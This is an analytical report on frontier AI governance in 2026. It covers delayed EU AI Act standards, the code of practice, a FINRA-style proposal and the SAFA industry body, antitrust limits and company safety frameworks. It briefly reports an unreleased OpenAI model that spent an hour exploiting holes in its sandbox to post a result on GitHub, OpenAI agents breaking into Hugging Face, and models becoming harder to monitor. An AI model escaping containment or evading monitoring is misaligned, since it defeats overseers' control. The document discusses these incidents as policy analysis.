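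The companies lost the dispute. The Commission ruled ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable, and JTC 21 went through it line by line, keeping what fitted and writing the rest itself. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024) reported that the committee also declined to develop two other key standards jointly with the international bodies. By Carpenter and Moss's test, the companies' attempt at influence failed because the final policy did not shift towards the industry. The dispute still delayed work on quality management by more than a year.

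### Late standards and later deadlines

The Commission asked for the standards in May 2023. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that CEN and CENELEC missed the first deadline of April 2025 and then an extended one of August 2025. In October 2025 they adopted emergency measures, announced in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The measures let small groups of experts finish the most delayed drafts and let a standard skip its final vote if the previous vote was favorable. A new calendar also set strict time limits for resolving comments, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). Short deadlines will be harder to meet for an organisation with one expert than for a company with ten.

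Only one standard was ready by late 2026. EN 18286, on quality management, covers how a company should organise itself to comply with the Act. CEN and CENELEC approved it in June 2026, and the Commission announced on October 19 that it had published the reference in the Official Journal, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). On October 21 the committee was still working on the other nine areas that the Commission had requested:

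- risk management, data quality and record-keeping;
- transparency, human oversight and accuracy;
- robustness, cybersecurity and conformity assessment.

So Europe still had no approved clause on acceptable risk.

The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. In June 2026 the EU passed the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed them to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products with their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. The missing standards were one of the official reasons.

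Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected large companies of deliberately causing the delay so that the work would stay with the international bodies. The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 did take time, and many companies wanted a postponement. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mercedes-Benz, publicly asked for a two-year pause.

But other causes would have delayed the standards in any case. Nobody had written harmonised standards to protect fundamental rights before, and few people do the work. A member of one national committee estimated that about 20 people kept track of it and at most five wrote standards. When the Commission reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, it found problems with their scope and level of detail. Uncertainty is also expensive for companies, especially small ones. Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025), in *Making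 digital regulation work*, interviewed 23 organisations and concluded that companies need at least 12 months to adapt to the standards. The researchers have ties to AI companies and investors, who benefit from more time, but companies would not have had even six months before August 2026.

Industry pressure is easier to see in the decision to postpone the rules than in the lateness of the standards. The Commission could have filled the gap with its own specifications, but it told the Ombudsman in February 2026 that it wasn't planning to, although it might issue guidance. Commission officials might not have done the task faster or better, since the committee was finding it so hard.

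The postponement also disappointed some who think the Act is too strict. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the Act overregulates high-risk systems and that the Omnibus mostly just delayed the rules. The delay may still be too short. If companies need 12 months, the remaining standards had to be ready by early December 2026, and in late October none of them was. Also in October, the Commission proposed changes to the whole standards system to make it faster and give smaller companies more say (EUbusiness, *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness*, 2026).

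### How experts and companies wrote the code of practice

The Act's rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but by October 2026 the Commission had not yet requested standards for them. The code of practice fills this gap, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter covers only the most capable models, which the Act treats as posing "systemic risk".

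The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting of the code of practice, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. Almost 1,000 organisations and individuals asked to take part, and the Commission received 430 written submissions before drafting began. The experts published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, took written comments on each, and released the final version in July 2025. They also held workshops with the companies that develop the models, and no other interested group could attend. Corporate Europe Observatory predicted that the companies would do most of the work there.

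The most disputed change concerned large-scale discrimination, which the first two drafts included among the systemic risks that every signatory had to assess. The third draft moved it to a list of risks that companies only had to consider, and members of the European Parliament who had helped negotiate the Act protested. The final code names four risks that companies must always assess: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Companies must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights.

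The change suited the companies, which had complained that the early drafts went beyond the Act. The American government was also attacking European technology rules at the time, which may have mattered as much as anything said in a workshop. The independent experts could also have made the change for a legal reason alone, since the Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and a much simpler program can discriminate against job applicants. Attributing the change to the industry would require knowing what the experts intended before the companies objected.

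### Who signed and what signing brings

The first list of signatories to the code, published in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French company Mistral. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show in some other way that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright rules. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer was on the list.

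A company that signs can use the code to show that it complies with the Act. The Commission promised signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty, and it can take their commitments into account when it sets a fine. Meta and other companies that did not sign must follow the same law without these advantages. Even for signatories, the code gives no presumption of conformity, which only a harmonised standard can provide.

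Mistral's chief executive had joined the call for a two-year pause weeks before the company signed. Google signed while warning that the Act and the code could slow AI in Europe. Companies may therefore sign because it is the easiest way to deal with a law they dislike, so their signatures are weak evidence that they like the code or that it is lenient.

### Privileged access, or rules that are too strict?

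Corporate Europe Observatory thinks the companies had too much influence over the code, and Meta thinks it requires too much of them. Both can be right, since a company can have better access than its critics and still fail to get what it wants.

The final text gives some support to each. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) note in *Regulating AI Agents* that the Act gives relatively little attention to malicious misuse of AI agents, while the code requires extensive measures against it. The code also requires signatories to have independent evaluators test their riskiest models, unless a model is as safe as one already assessed or the company cannot find a qualified evaluator. These requirements are hard to reconcile with the idea that the companies simply weakened the rules. The code could still favor the leading developers if they already do most of what it requires and newcomers don't.

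But the code also leaves much to the companies' judgement, and Gardhouse and colleagues fear this could weaken the limits on AI agents. Commitment 8, for example, requires a company to decide who is responsible for managing risk, give those people adequate resources, and promote a "healthy risk culture". The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published more than a year after the code, still had to interpret this commitment, and it set out a detailed checklist for assigning the responsibilities. Boeing's certification unit might have satisfied much of such a checklist, even though many of its members felt under pressure.

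### Enforcement since August 2026

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Its first publicly known steps have been requests for information. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents, including how many there had been, how they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. One incident that worried EU officials was a break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

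Both companies had signed the code, so signing has not protected them from the regulator's questions. Four months is too short to judge more than that, because both a careful regulator and a timid one would ask for information before imposing a fine. Nobody can yet judge how well the harmonised standards work either, because the rules they support do not apply until December 2027.

In an open letter, several advocacy groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to enforce the rules fully, with fines or removal from the market if necessary. They pointed out that the strictest obligations depend on what companies declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. The Act already lets the Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint experts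 to do it. Unless the Commission has people who can carry out such tests, it will have to check the companies' answers against the companies' own documents.

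## Stockbrokers' self-regulator FINRA and the plan to copy it for frontier AI

The United States has no federal law like the AI Act. In 2026, its leading developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) proposed to fill the gap with a body that the industry would pay for and help run. They based the proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private corporation that regulates American stockbrokers and can bar them from the profession.

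### How FINRA gets its power

In the 1930s thousands of American brokers traded shares outside the stock exchanges. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which Congress created in 1934, had too few people to supervise them all. The brokers had a voluntary association, the Investment Bankers Conference, but it could do little to a broker who ignored it or never joined. The Maloney Act of 1938 offered such associations legal powers in exchange for SEC supervision. The next year the brokers registered the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), which became FINRA in 2007 when it merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange.

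Membership was voluntary at first, but staying out was expensive because the act let members deny outsiders the discounts they gave each other. In 1983 Congress made membership compulsory for nearly every firm that trades securities with the public. A broker therefore can't undercut its competitors by refusing to join, as a gene-synthesis company could.

FINRA oversees roughly 3,300 firms and more than 600,000 people, and the firms' fees pay for most of its work. It writes rules on how brokers must treat customers, inspects the firms and monitors trading for manipulation. It can fine firms and brokers, suspend or bar a broker, or expel a firm, which usually puts the firm out of business. The threat of exclusion matters more than the fines, because a federal appeals court ruled in 2011 that FINRA cannot sue to collect them, so a broker who has left the industry can often ignore a fine.

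The SEC must approve most of FINRA's rules before they take effect. It can also change those rules itself, inspect FINRA and overturn its penalties on appeal. William O. Douglas, who chaired the SEC in the late 1930s, compared the government's role to keeping a loaded shotgun behind the door. DeMarzo and colleagues later modelled this kind of threat.

### How Nasdaq dealers avoided odd eighths

NASD also owned Nasdaq, the electronic stock market it had launched in 1971, so it policed the same dealers who brought business to its market. A Nasdaq dealer offers to buy a share at one price and sell it at a slightly higher one, and earns the difference, called the spread. In the early 1990s dealers quoted most prices in eighths of a dollar. With many dealers competing for the same customers, some should have offered to buy at $20 and sell at $20⅛.

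Two finance professors, Christie and Schultz (1994), examined 100 heavily traded Nasdaq stocks. For 70 of them, including Apple, dealers almost never quoted prices ending in odd eighths of a dollar. That kept the spread at 25 cents or more, so someone who bought 1,000 shares and immediately resold them lost at least $250, compared with $125 at a spread of one eighth. Trading activity and the other usual influences on spreads did not explain the pattern, and the professors asked whether the dealers were colluding.

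The dealers' reaction was stronger evidence. Newspapers reported the finding on May 26 and 27, 1994. On May 27 dealers in Microsoft, Intel, Cisco and Amgen began to use odd eighths, and the average spread in these stocks fell by nearly half, too sudden a drop to be explained by a fall in the cost of dealing in shares.

In July 1996 the Justice Department sued 24 firms for fixing prices and settled with them. The SEC's own investigation, published in August, found that dealers had followed a pricing convention and pressured those who broke it. It also found that NASD had information about the convention as early as 1990 but did not act on it properly. NASD had been lax when dealers refused to honor their quotes or reported trades late, but keen to discipline small firms that used its automatic trading system to profit from dealers' out-of-date prices.

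The dealers' agreement was ordinary collusion, and the capture was in how NASD treated it. By Carpenter and Moss's test, this is one of the better-supported cases of capture, because the SEC could compare NASD's conduct with existing rules and show that the dealers had undue influence over the staff and committees that enforced them. It also combines the two kinds of capture, since NASD enforced its rules weakly against the dealers and strictly against the small firms whose trading cost the dealers money.

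The SEC censured NASD and ordered it to keep its regulatory arm separate from Nasdaq, give people from outside the industry at least half the seats on its governing boards, and spend an extra $100 million over five years on surveillance and enforcement. The dealers paid investors about $1 billion to settle a private lawsuit, and NASD later sold Nasdaq.

Two academics uncovered this, not the self-regulator. They were able to because outsiders could get records of every dealer's quotes. Two government agencies then forced NASD to change. AI companies own most of the equivalent records about AI, such as safety test results and near-miss reports.

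### FINRA since the reforms

Critics still think FINRA is too gentle with the firms that pay for it. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of putting brokerages ahead of investors. Brad Bennett, FINRA's former head of enforcement, has said that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay occasional fines of several million dollars than to comply. For example, if compliance costs a firm $5 million a year and breaking the rules brings a $10 million fine every four years, the firm saves an average of $2.5 million a year by breaking them.

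FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk brokerages as "restricted". It applied the label to no firms in the first year, although SLCG Economic Consulting thought at least 13 deserved it. SLCG advises securities litigation firms and used its own criteria, so its count doesn't prove that FINRA was wrong about each of them, but it is suspicious that FINRA labeled none.

The best data on broker misconduct comes from FINRA, which publishes brokers' disciplinary records. Egan, Matvos and Seru (2019) used them in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* to show that about 7% of financial advisers had a record of misconduct and that roughly a third of those were repeat offenders. This looks bad for FINRA, but researchers can at least check its record, which they can't do with INPO's secret grades for nuclear plants. A government regulator might not have done better. FINRA missed the fraud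 of Bernard Madoff, whose brokerage was a member, but so did the SEC, which had received detailed warnings about him.

FINRA's powers have also led to a constitutional challenge. In 2022 a FINRA panel ordered the expulsion of Alpine Securities, a brokerage in Utah, for offences that included misusing customers' money, and Alpine appealed. FINRA then accused Alpine of disobeying the panel's order to stop and tried to expel it through a faster procedure. Alpine sued, arguing that a private body may not use the government's power to enforce the law.

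In November 2024 a federal appeals court in Washington gave Alpine a narrow victory, holding that FINRA probably cannot expel a firm before the SEC has had a chance to review the decision. But the court let FINRA continue its case, and in June 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear the dispute. One of the three appeals judges, Justin Walker, would have ruled much more broadly against FINRA. Congress copied the FINRA model for horse racing in 2020, and appeals courts have disagreed about whether the racing regulator's enforcement powers are constitutional. An AI regulator with similar powers would probably face the same lawsuits, and close government supervision would be its best defence.

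### Hassabis's proposal

In June 2026 the US government used export controls to keep foreigners from using Anthropic's best models. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* reports that Anthropic then spent two and a half weeks negotiating the models' release, without any established procedure. OpenAI agreed to limit its new model, GPT-5.6, to government-vetted partners. Both companies thought the government had overreacted, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Whatever they thought about safety, they therefore had a commercial reason to want a predictable regulator.

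Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published a proposal on July 14. Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, suggests a standards body like FINRA that the US government would oversee and the industry would mostly fund, so that it could afford top researchers and enough computing power for large tests. It would work as follows:

- The body chooses a set of benchmarks, and any model that scores above certain thresholds counts as frontier, whichever country it comes from. Models below the thresholds are exempt.
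- Developers of frontier models voluntarily share them with the body up to 30 days before release.
- The body works with government agencies and national laboratories to test for dangerous abilities, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and for signs of deception.
- Once the tests have proved effective, a frontier model has to pass them before anyone can deploy it in the US market.

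Hassabis also wants the body to be able to coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies if the danger becomes serious enough. He told Axios that most of its board should be independent and that the body should ideally start work before the end of the year.

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Satya Nadella of Microsoft, rivals who rarely agree, all praised the plan. Yoshua Bengio, who helped draft Europe's code of practice, accepted the practical case for starting with voluntary rules but wanted a precise timetable for making them mandatory. Without a timetable, the tests bind no one until somebody declares them "effective and robust", so the companies would have a reason to keep finding flaws in them.

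A review just before release would also come too late for incidents that happen during internal testing. In July OpenAI disclosed that an unreleased model undergoing such testing had spent an hour finding and exploiting holes in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, so that it could post a result on the website GitHub.

Companies would also help write the body's early tests, since Hassabis expects it to consult them at first. A developer that knows the questions can train a model to pass. Hassabis anticipates this and wants the body to eventually write secret tests, but it would need enough independent experts to do so.

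### Who should hold the power, and who should pay?

The FAA-style agency that Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants would have the power from its first day to block a dangerous model, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. The industry would not sit on its board or fund it, but the agency would still know less than the companies do, just as the FAA knew less than Boeing about MCAS. The government's testing office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), shows how hard it is to find neutral experts. Kahn reports that the Trump administration replaced its first choice to lead the office because he had once worked for Anthropic, and that the next director resigned after about three months.

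An agency would also answer to the president. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, points out that since a Supreme Court decision in June, the president effectively controls every federal agency except the Federal Reserve. A president could then have the agency block a company's model because the company had criticized the government. But federal oversight of a FINRA-style body would have the same weakness, because the SEC now answers to the president too.

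Years earlier, Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had suggested a third arrangement called regulatory markets. The government sets the outcome it wants, such as a maximum rate of accidents, and licenses private regulators that can show their methods achieve it. Each AI company has to hire one of these regulators but can choose which. The regulators compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government checks their results and takes away the licence of any that fail.

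Having regulators compete for customers could work well for self-driving cars, which crash often enough for the government to see which regulator is doing its job. It is much riskier when the danger is a rare disaster. A lax regulator could go for years without one and meanwhile attract the most customers, as lenient auditors did in Gujarat. Assigning regulators at random would fix that but would also remove most of the competition that is supposed to improve them.

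In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Council on Foreign Relations), Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy accept a FINRA-like body but want to split its work and funding into three parts. AI companies would not fund the specifications that define what "safe" and "tested" mean, but they could fund shared testing equipment and software. Institutions with a record of serving the public would do the evaluations, and the companies would commit money and access for several years, including to models they use only internally. The requirement to give access to internal models would cover the incident with OpenAI's unreleased model.

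Nguyen and colleagues draw their warning from the credit-rating agencies, which bond issuers paid to rate their bonds and which lost the public's trust in the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA tries to limit such conflicts by giving public governors more seats than industry governors. Nguyen and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because public members can develop conflicts of their own over time. They don't say who would pay for the specifications instead of the industry. Taxpayers or donors would have to, and they would compete for experts with some of the richest companies in the world.

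Accountants found a partial solution to this problem. Gadinis describes how the profession's bodies set up an international committee in 1973 to write accounting standards. The SEC refused to recognize its rules unless the committee changed, and in 2001 a new board replaced it. The new members worked full-time, gave up their ties to accounting firms and drew salaries from a foundation they did not control. Since 2009 a group of public authorities has been able to veto appointments to the board but not its standards. The industry could thus pay for the rules without controlling them, but the reform came after almost three decades and only under pressure from a regulator that could withhold recognition. Companies still choose and pay the auditors who apply the standards.

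### From a draft order to a private plan

Three days after Hassabis published the essay, Bloomberg reported that the White House was already reviewing a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. According to Bloomberg's article, republished by Claims Journal, the new regulator would report to the SEC, but Gadinis later wrote that it would report to a Treasury official. The difference matters because the SEC has decades of experience supervising a self-regulator and the Treasury has much less.

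The administration drafted an executive order to create the organisation, but the order had stalled by late August (The Information, *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*; Hess, 2026, *US still pinning down AI approach*). Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, had objected to the plan in a phone call with President Trump in the week of August 17. According to The News International's *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator plan* (2026), he didn't ask Trump to drop the plan, but argued that the people running the body should share Trump's preference for light regulation, which would have been another way to weaken it.

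Reports differ on how much this mattered. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, writes that the order failed to win enough support inside the administration. 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a detailed Chinese account, blames opposition from Zuckerberg and from Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia. These accounts could both be true, since officials may have listened to the two men. If so, two companies helped stop a regulator that three others wanted, and the industry had no single interest. The government's choices were narrow in any case. Constantin (2026), in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run*, found in early September that neither model under consideration was a government agency.

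The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before it would get more involved. On September 14, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) reported their talks. OpenAI confirmed the next day that the three companies were working on a standards body, as The Straits Times (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*.

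### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

On September 24, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the group's tentative name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). The three companies intended to set it up without government oversight, which was its most important difference from FINRA. They hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

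Under the plan, SAFA would support outside testing of models before their release, write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents, spell out what the companies' existing voluntary promises require, and certify auditors. Certifying auditors could soon become important, because the companies that signed the White House accord of September 2026 have to hire outside auditors, and somebody has to decide which auditors are competent.

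The working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. CAISI already does some of this work, but some members doubted that it had the resources to keep up and wanted to add tests of their own. The group had not settled the rules for membership either, and Stan notes that the founders had not set out any enforcement powers.

The people the working group had discussed for the top jobs included Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, who was President Biden's science adviser. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. The group had not yet approached some of the candidates. Respected leaders would help, but they would depend on the companies for information and perhaps money, and they could do little except resign if a company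 ignored them.

SAFA does not seem to have launched publicly by early December 2026, and no one has publicly defined its enforcement powers. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum, an earlier safety body that the same three companies founded with Microsoft, doubted that another organisation would solve much. This person said that companies and politicians sometimes create new institutions in response to public worry.

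### Should AI companies get an antitrust exemption?

American antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If three AI companies agree to delay their next models by six months, they may prevent a disaster, but they also save the cost of racing each other and can keep selling their current models without facing new ones from their rivals. A cartel could make the same agreement for those benefits, so the companies fear that a court would treat them as a cartel.

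AI companies have asked for two different forms of protection. The first is a narrow exemption for companies that share information about threats, which Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, backed in July 2026, according to Mills (2026) in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*. The second is a broad exemption that would let the companies coordinate a slowdown, which they have raised with Congress and federal regulators. The Trump administration called this bid "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026) call it a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

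The companies may need less than they are asking for. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues that existing law already gives companies several ways to work together on safety, with different degrees of protection (Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). Courts usually weigh a joint standard's benefits against its harm to competition, and a company can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would object to a plan. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors whether existing law was enough or the agencies needed to give clearer guidance.

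An agreement among AI companies to slow down is harder to defend under existing law than a shared test. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down a professional rule that stopped engineers from competing on price. The engineers argued that cheap bids led to unsafe buildings. The court held that competitors may not justify an agreement by claiming that competition itself is dangerous, since Congress had already decided in favor of competition. The AI companies' argument for a slowdown is similar, so their fear of a lawsuit is reasonable.

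But antitrust law also protects outsiders from standards bodies. In the early 1980s, makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring learned that a private association might add plastic pipe to its model electrical code, which many state and local governments turned into law. The steel companies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal at its annual meeting, where it failed by 394 votes to 390. A plastic pipe maker sued, and in 1988 the Supreme Court refused to give the steel companies antitrust immunity. A broad exemption for AI companies could leave the victim of similar vote-packing without a remedy.

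Small companies and developers of open models, which anyone can download and modify, are the most likely victims. Axios notes that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic already have the lawyers and security teams to get through a complicated certification process, while startups would find it much harder. Defenders reply that Hassabis would exempt every model below the frontier and give open-source developers seats on the board. A company with enough money to train a frontier model could probably also pay for testing.

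This reply works well for small startups but less well for open models that reach the frontier. Suppose SAFA requires safeguards that users cannot remove. Anyone who downloads an open model can try to remove its safeguards, so every such model might fail. The rule could be justified if the model helps people make biological weapons, because nobody can recall it once it is public. But the rule would also eliminate the cheapest competition to the three companies that founded SAFA. The result of Carpenter and Moss's test would depend on how dangerous the models are, and the companies with the most to gain from the rule would have written the test that measures that danger.

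SAFA does not expect to evaluate Meta or most developers of open models in its first round. That spares them the cost of evaluation for now, but unless they get a say anyway, their competitors will write rules that may bind them later. Their absence also limits what a private slowdown could achieve. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model that rivalled more expensive ones from OpenAI and Anthropic. If the three founders paused while Meta and Moonshot continued, the founders would lose customers and the public would get only part of the safety benefit.

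Congress could let AI companies share threat information at little risk, because they can warn each other about an attack without discussing prices or release dates. For slowdowns, the supervision of brokers is a better model than a general exemption. In 1975 the Supreme Court held that antitrust law did not apply to some of NASD's restrictions on mutual fund sales, because the SEC had the authority to supervise them. The Nasdaq dealers had no such protection when they fixed their spreads without the SEC's approval. Congress could likewise require a public authority to approve each slowdown, set an end date and hear objections from companies outside the agreement. If SAFA's founders wanted the exemption without the supervision, they would be asking for much more than the brokers received.

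### How much of FINRA would SAFA keep?

| Feature | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | SAFA as of late September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government oversight | SEC, under the Maloney Act | Federal, details open | None |
| Membership | Compulsory for nearly all firms that deal with the public | Voluntary review at first, later a condition of release in the US | Undecided |
| Funding | Mostly members' fees | Mostly industry | No published plan |
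| Approval of rules | SEC approves most of them | Not specified | No outside approval |
| Checks | Own inspectors | Own tests, with government laboratories | Certified auditors and support for outside tests; own tests undecided |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension and expulsion | Eventually, no release in the US | Not set out |
| Board | More public than industry governors | Mostly independent | Undecided |
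| Appeals | SEC, then the courts | Not described | Not described |

SAFA would write industry standards, as FINRA does, but so far it lacks nearly everything that makes brokers obey FINRA. Because it plans to certify auditors, it looks more like the oil industry's Center for Offshore Safety. The nuclear industry's INPO has no legal powers either, but the NRC can close its members' plants, while CAISI has no comparable authority over AI companies.

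The companies can start a voluntary body without waiting for Congress, and it avoids the constitutional problem in the Alpine case because it exercises no government power. A later law could also adopt the standards it had already written. But a future regulator might then inherit rules that three companies wrote for themselves, much as the Interior Department inherited the oil lobby's drilling standards.

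The brokers tried a purely voluntary association in the 1930s and needed the Maloney Act within a few years. SAFA's founders could use contracts to bind themselves more firmly than the brokers did. For example, each company could put down a large deposit, which it would lose if it released a model that had failed a test or if it left SAFA to avoid a test. If a three-month delay would cost the company $3 billion in profit, the deposit would have to be more than $3 billion.

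## AI companies' own safety frameworks and the White House accord of 2026

The Standards Authority is still being set up, so American rules for frontier AI rest mostly on documents that the AI companies write themselves. In 2023 the companies made promises to the White House. Three states have since passed laws that require companies to publish their safety plans, and in September 2026 six companies signed new promises alongside President Trump. Under all these arrangements, each company decides how much risk is acceptable. The arrangements differ in who can find out whether a company keeps its word and what happens if it doesn't.

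### How well the companies kept their 2023 promises

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined a year later. Among other things, the companies promised to have internal and outside testers attack their models, to share information about dangers, to report publicly on what their models can do, and to protect their unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run). They intended to keep these promises until laws covered the same issues.

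The White House created no way to check whether companies kept their commitments. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a program to detect insider threats, and looked for evidence in what each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company, then settled their disagreements with the rest of the team.

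The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best, with 25 of the 30 points, and Apple did worst, with four. Companies scored only 17% on protecting model weights, and 11 of the 16 got no points for it at all. Five of the six companies that signed the 2026 accord had also made the 2023 commitments. Four of them scored well above the average, and Nvidia scored slightly below it:

| Company | Share of the 30 points |
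|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Meta | 67% |
| Nvidia | 50% |

These scores measure what companies published, which can differ from what they did. Only one of the eight commitments was about public reporting, and a company may have good reasons to keep quiet about its security. Other scores were generous. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-made sound and images, many because they made no models that produce either. The promises were so vague that the two scorers initially disagreed on about a quarter of the answers.

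The study also can't show whether the promises changed anyone's behavior. The first seven companies to sign averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that joined in September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments were closer to the first group's existing practices. If so, much of the leading companies' good scores reflects things they would have done anyway. The researchers recommended that future commitments be precise, suited to each company's business and publicly verifiable, for example through a report six months after signing.

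### What a safety framework contains

A safety framework is a document in which an AI company states which risks it tests for and what it will do if a model reaches a danger threshold. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 was the first well-known example, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their own within a year.

The company first chooses a danger, such as a model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon, and describes the ability that would worry it. It then tests new models for that ability. The company promises that if a model has the ability, it will add safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous answers or tighter security around the weights, before releasing the model or, in some cases, training it further.

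Suppose 10% of volunteers can complete a harmless practice version of a dangerous laboratory task using only the internet, and 30% can do it with a new model's help. Under their own frameworks, a company with a threshold of 20% has to add safeguards, while a company with a threshold of 50% can release the same model as it is. Real thresholds are often less exact. A framework's threshold may be whether a model would significantly help someone with basic scientific training, which leaves the company to decide what counts as significant.

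It made sense to start this way because in 2023 nobody outside the companies knew much about how to test for such abilities, and a threshold fixed in law would soon have been out of date. But a company that writes its own threshold can move it when a valuable model is about to cross it.

### What a law adds when the company still sets the threshold

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, made these frameworks a legal requirement. Its main provisions apply to companies that train the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how it decides whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. But it lets each company set the thresholds for judging whether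 a model poses that risk.

Even so, the law adds a good deal. Companies must now have a framework, and if they make an important change to it, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and they may not punish safety staff for reporting catastrophic dangers to the authorities. Most importantly, a company that breaks its own framework breaks the law and can be liable for up to $1 million per violation.

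The law does little to prevent weak promises, but it does a lot to stop companies from quietly dropping the promises they make. In the example above, the company with the 50% threshold would be acting legally, though its customers and critics could see that a competitor was stricter. If the company released a model that scored 60% without the safeguards it had promised, California's attorney general could sue.

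But the fine is small. Even the smallest company covered earns more than $1 million a day, so the penalty would hardly deter a company that expected large profits from an early release. The law also makes precise promises riskier than vague ones. If a company commits to stop at 20%, it is easy to show that it broke its promise at 30%, but a company that commits to "appropriate" safeguards can nearly always argue that it complied. Unless the state sets some minimum, a company's lawyers will have a reason to recommend the vaguer wording.

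New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will also require frameworks from developers with more than $500 million in revenue, but gives them only 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Fines reach $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, goes further. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

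Audits fix one weakness of the California law, which otherwise depends on a whistleblower, an incident or the company's own documents to reveal a breach. But when an auditor checks a company against its own framework, the company with the 50% threshold passes as easily as the one with the 20% threshold. Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits, and that lawmakers are still learning the pitfalls.

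### Anthropic drops a promise and delays a model

Anthropic is a good test of the shared-interest argument because its leaders talk about catastrophe more than almost anyone else in the industry. In its original framework, Anthropic promised to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle, whatever its competitors did. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, arguing that the world could end up less safe if a careful developer stopped while less careful ones carried on.

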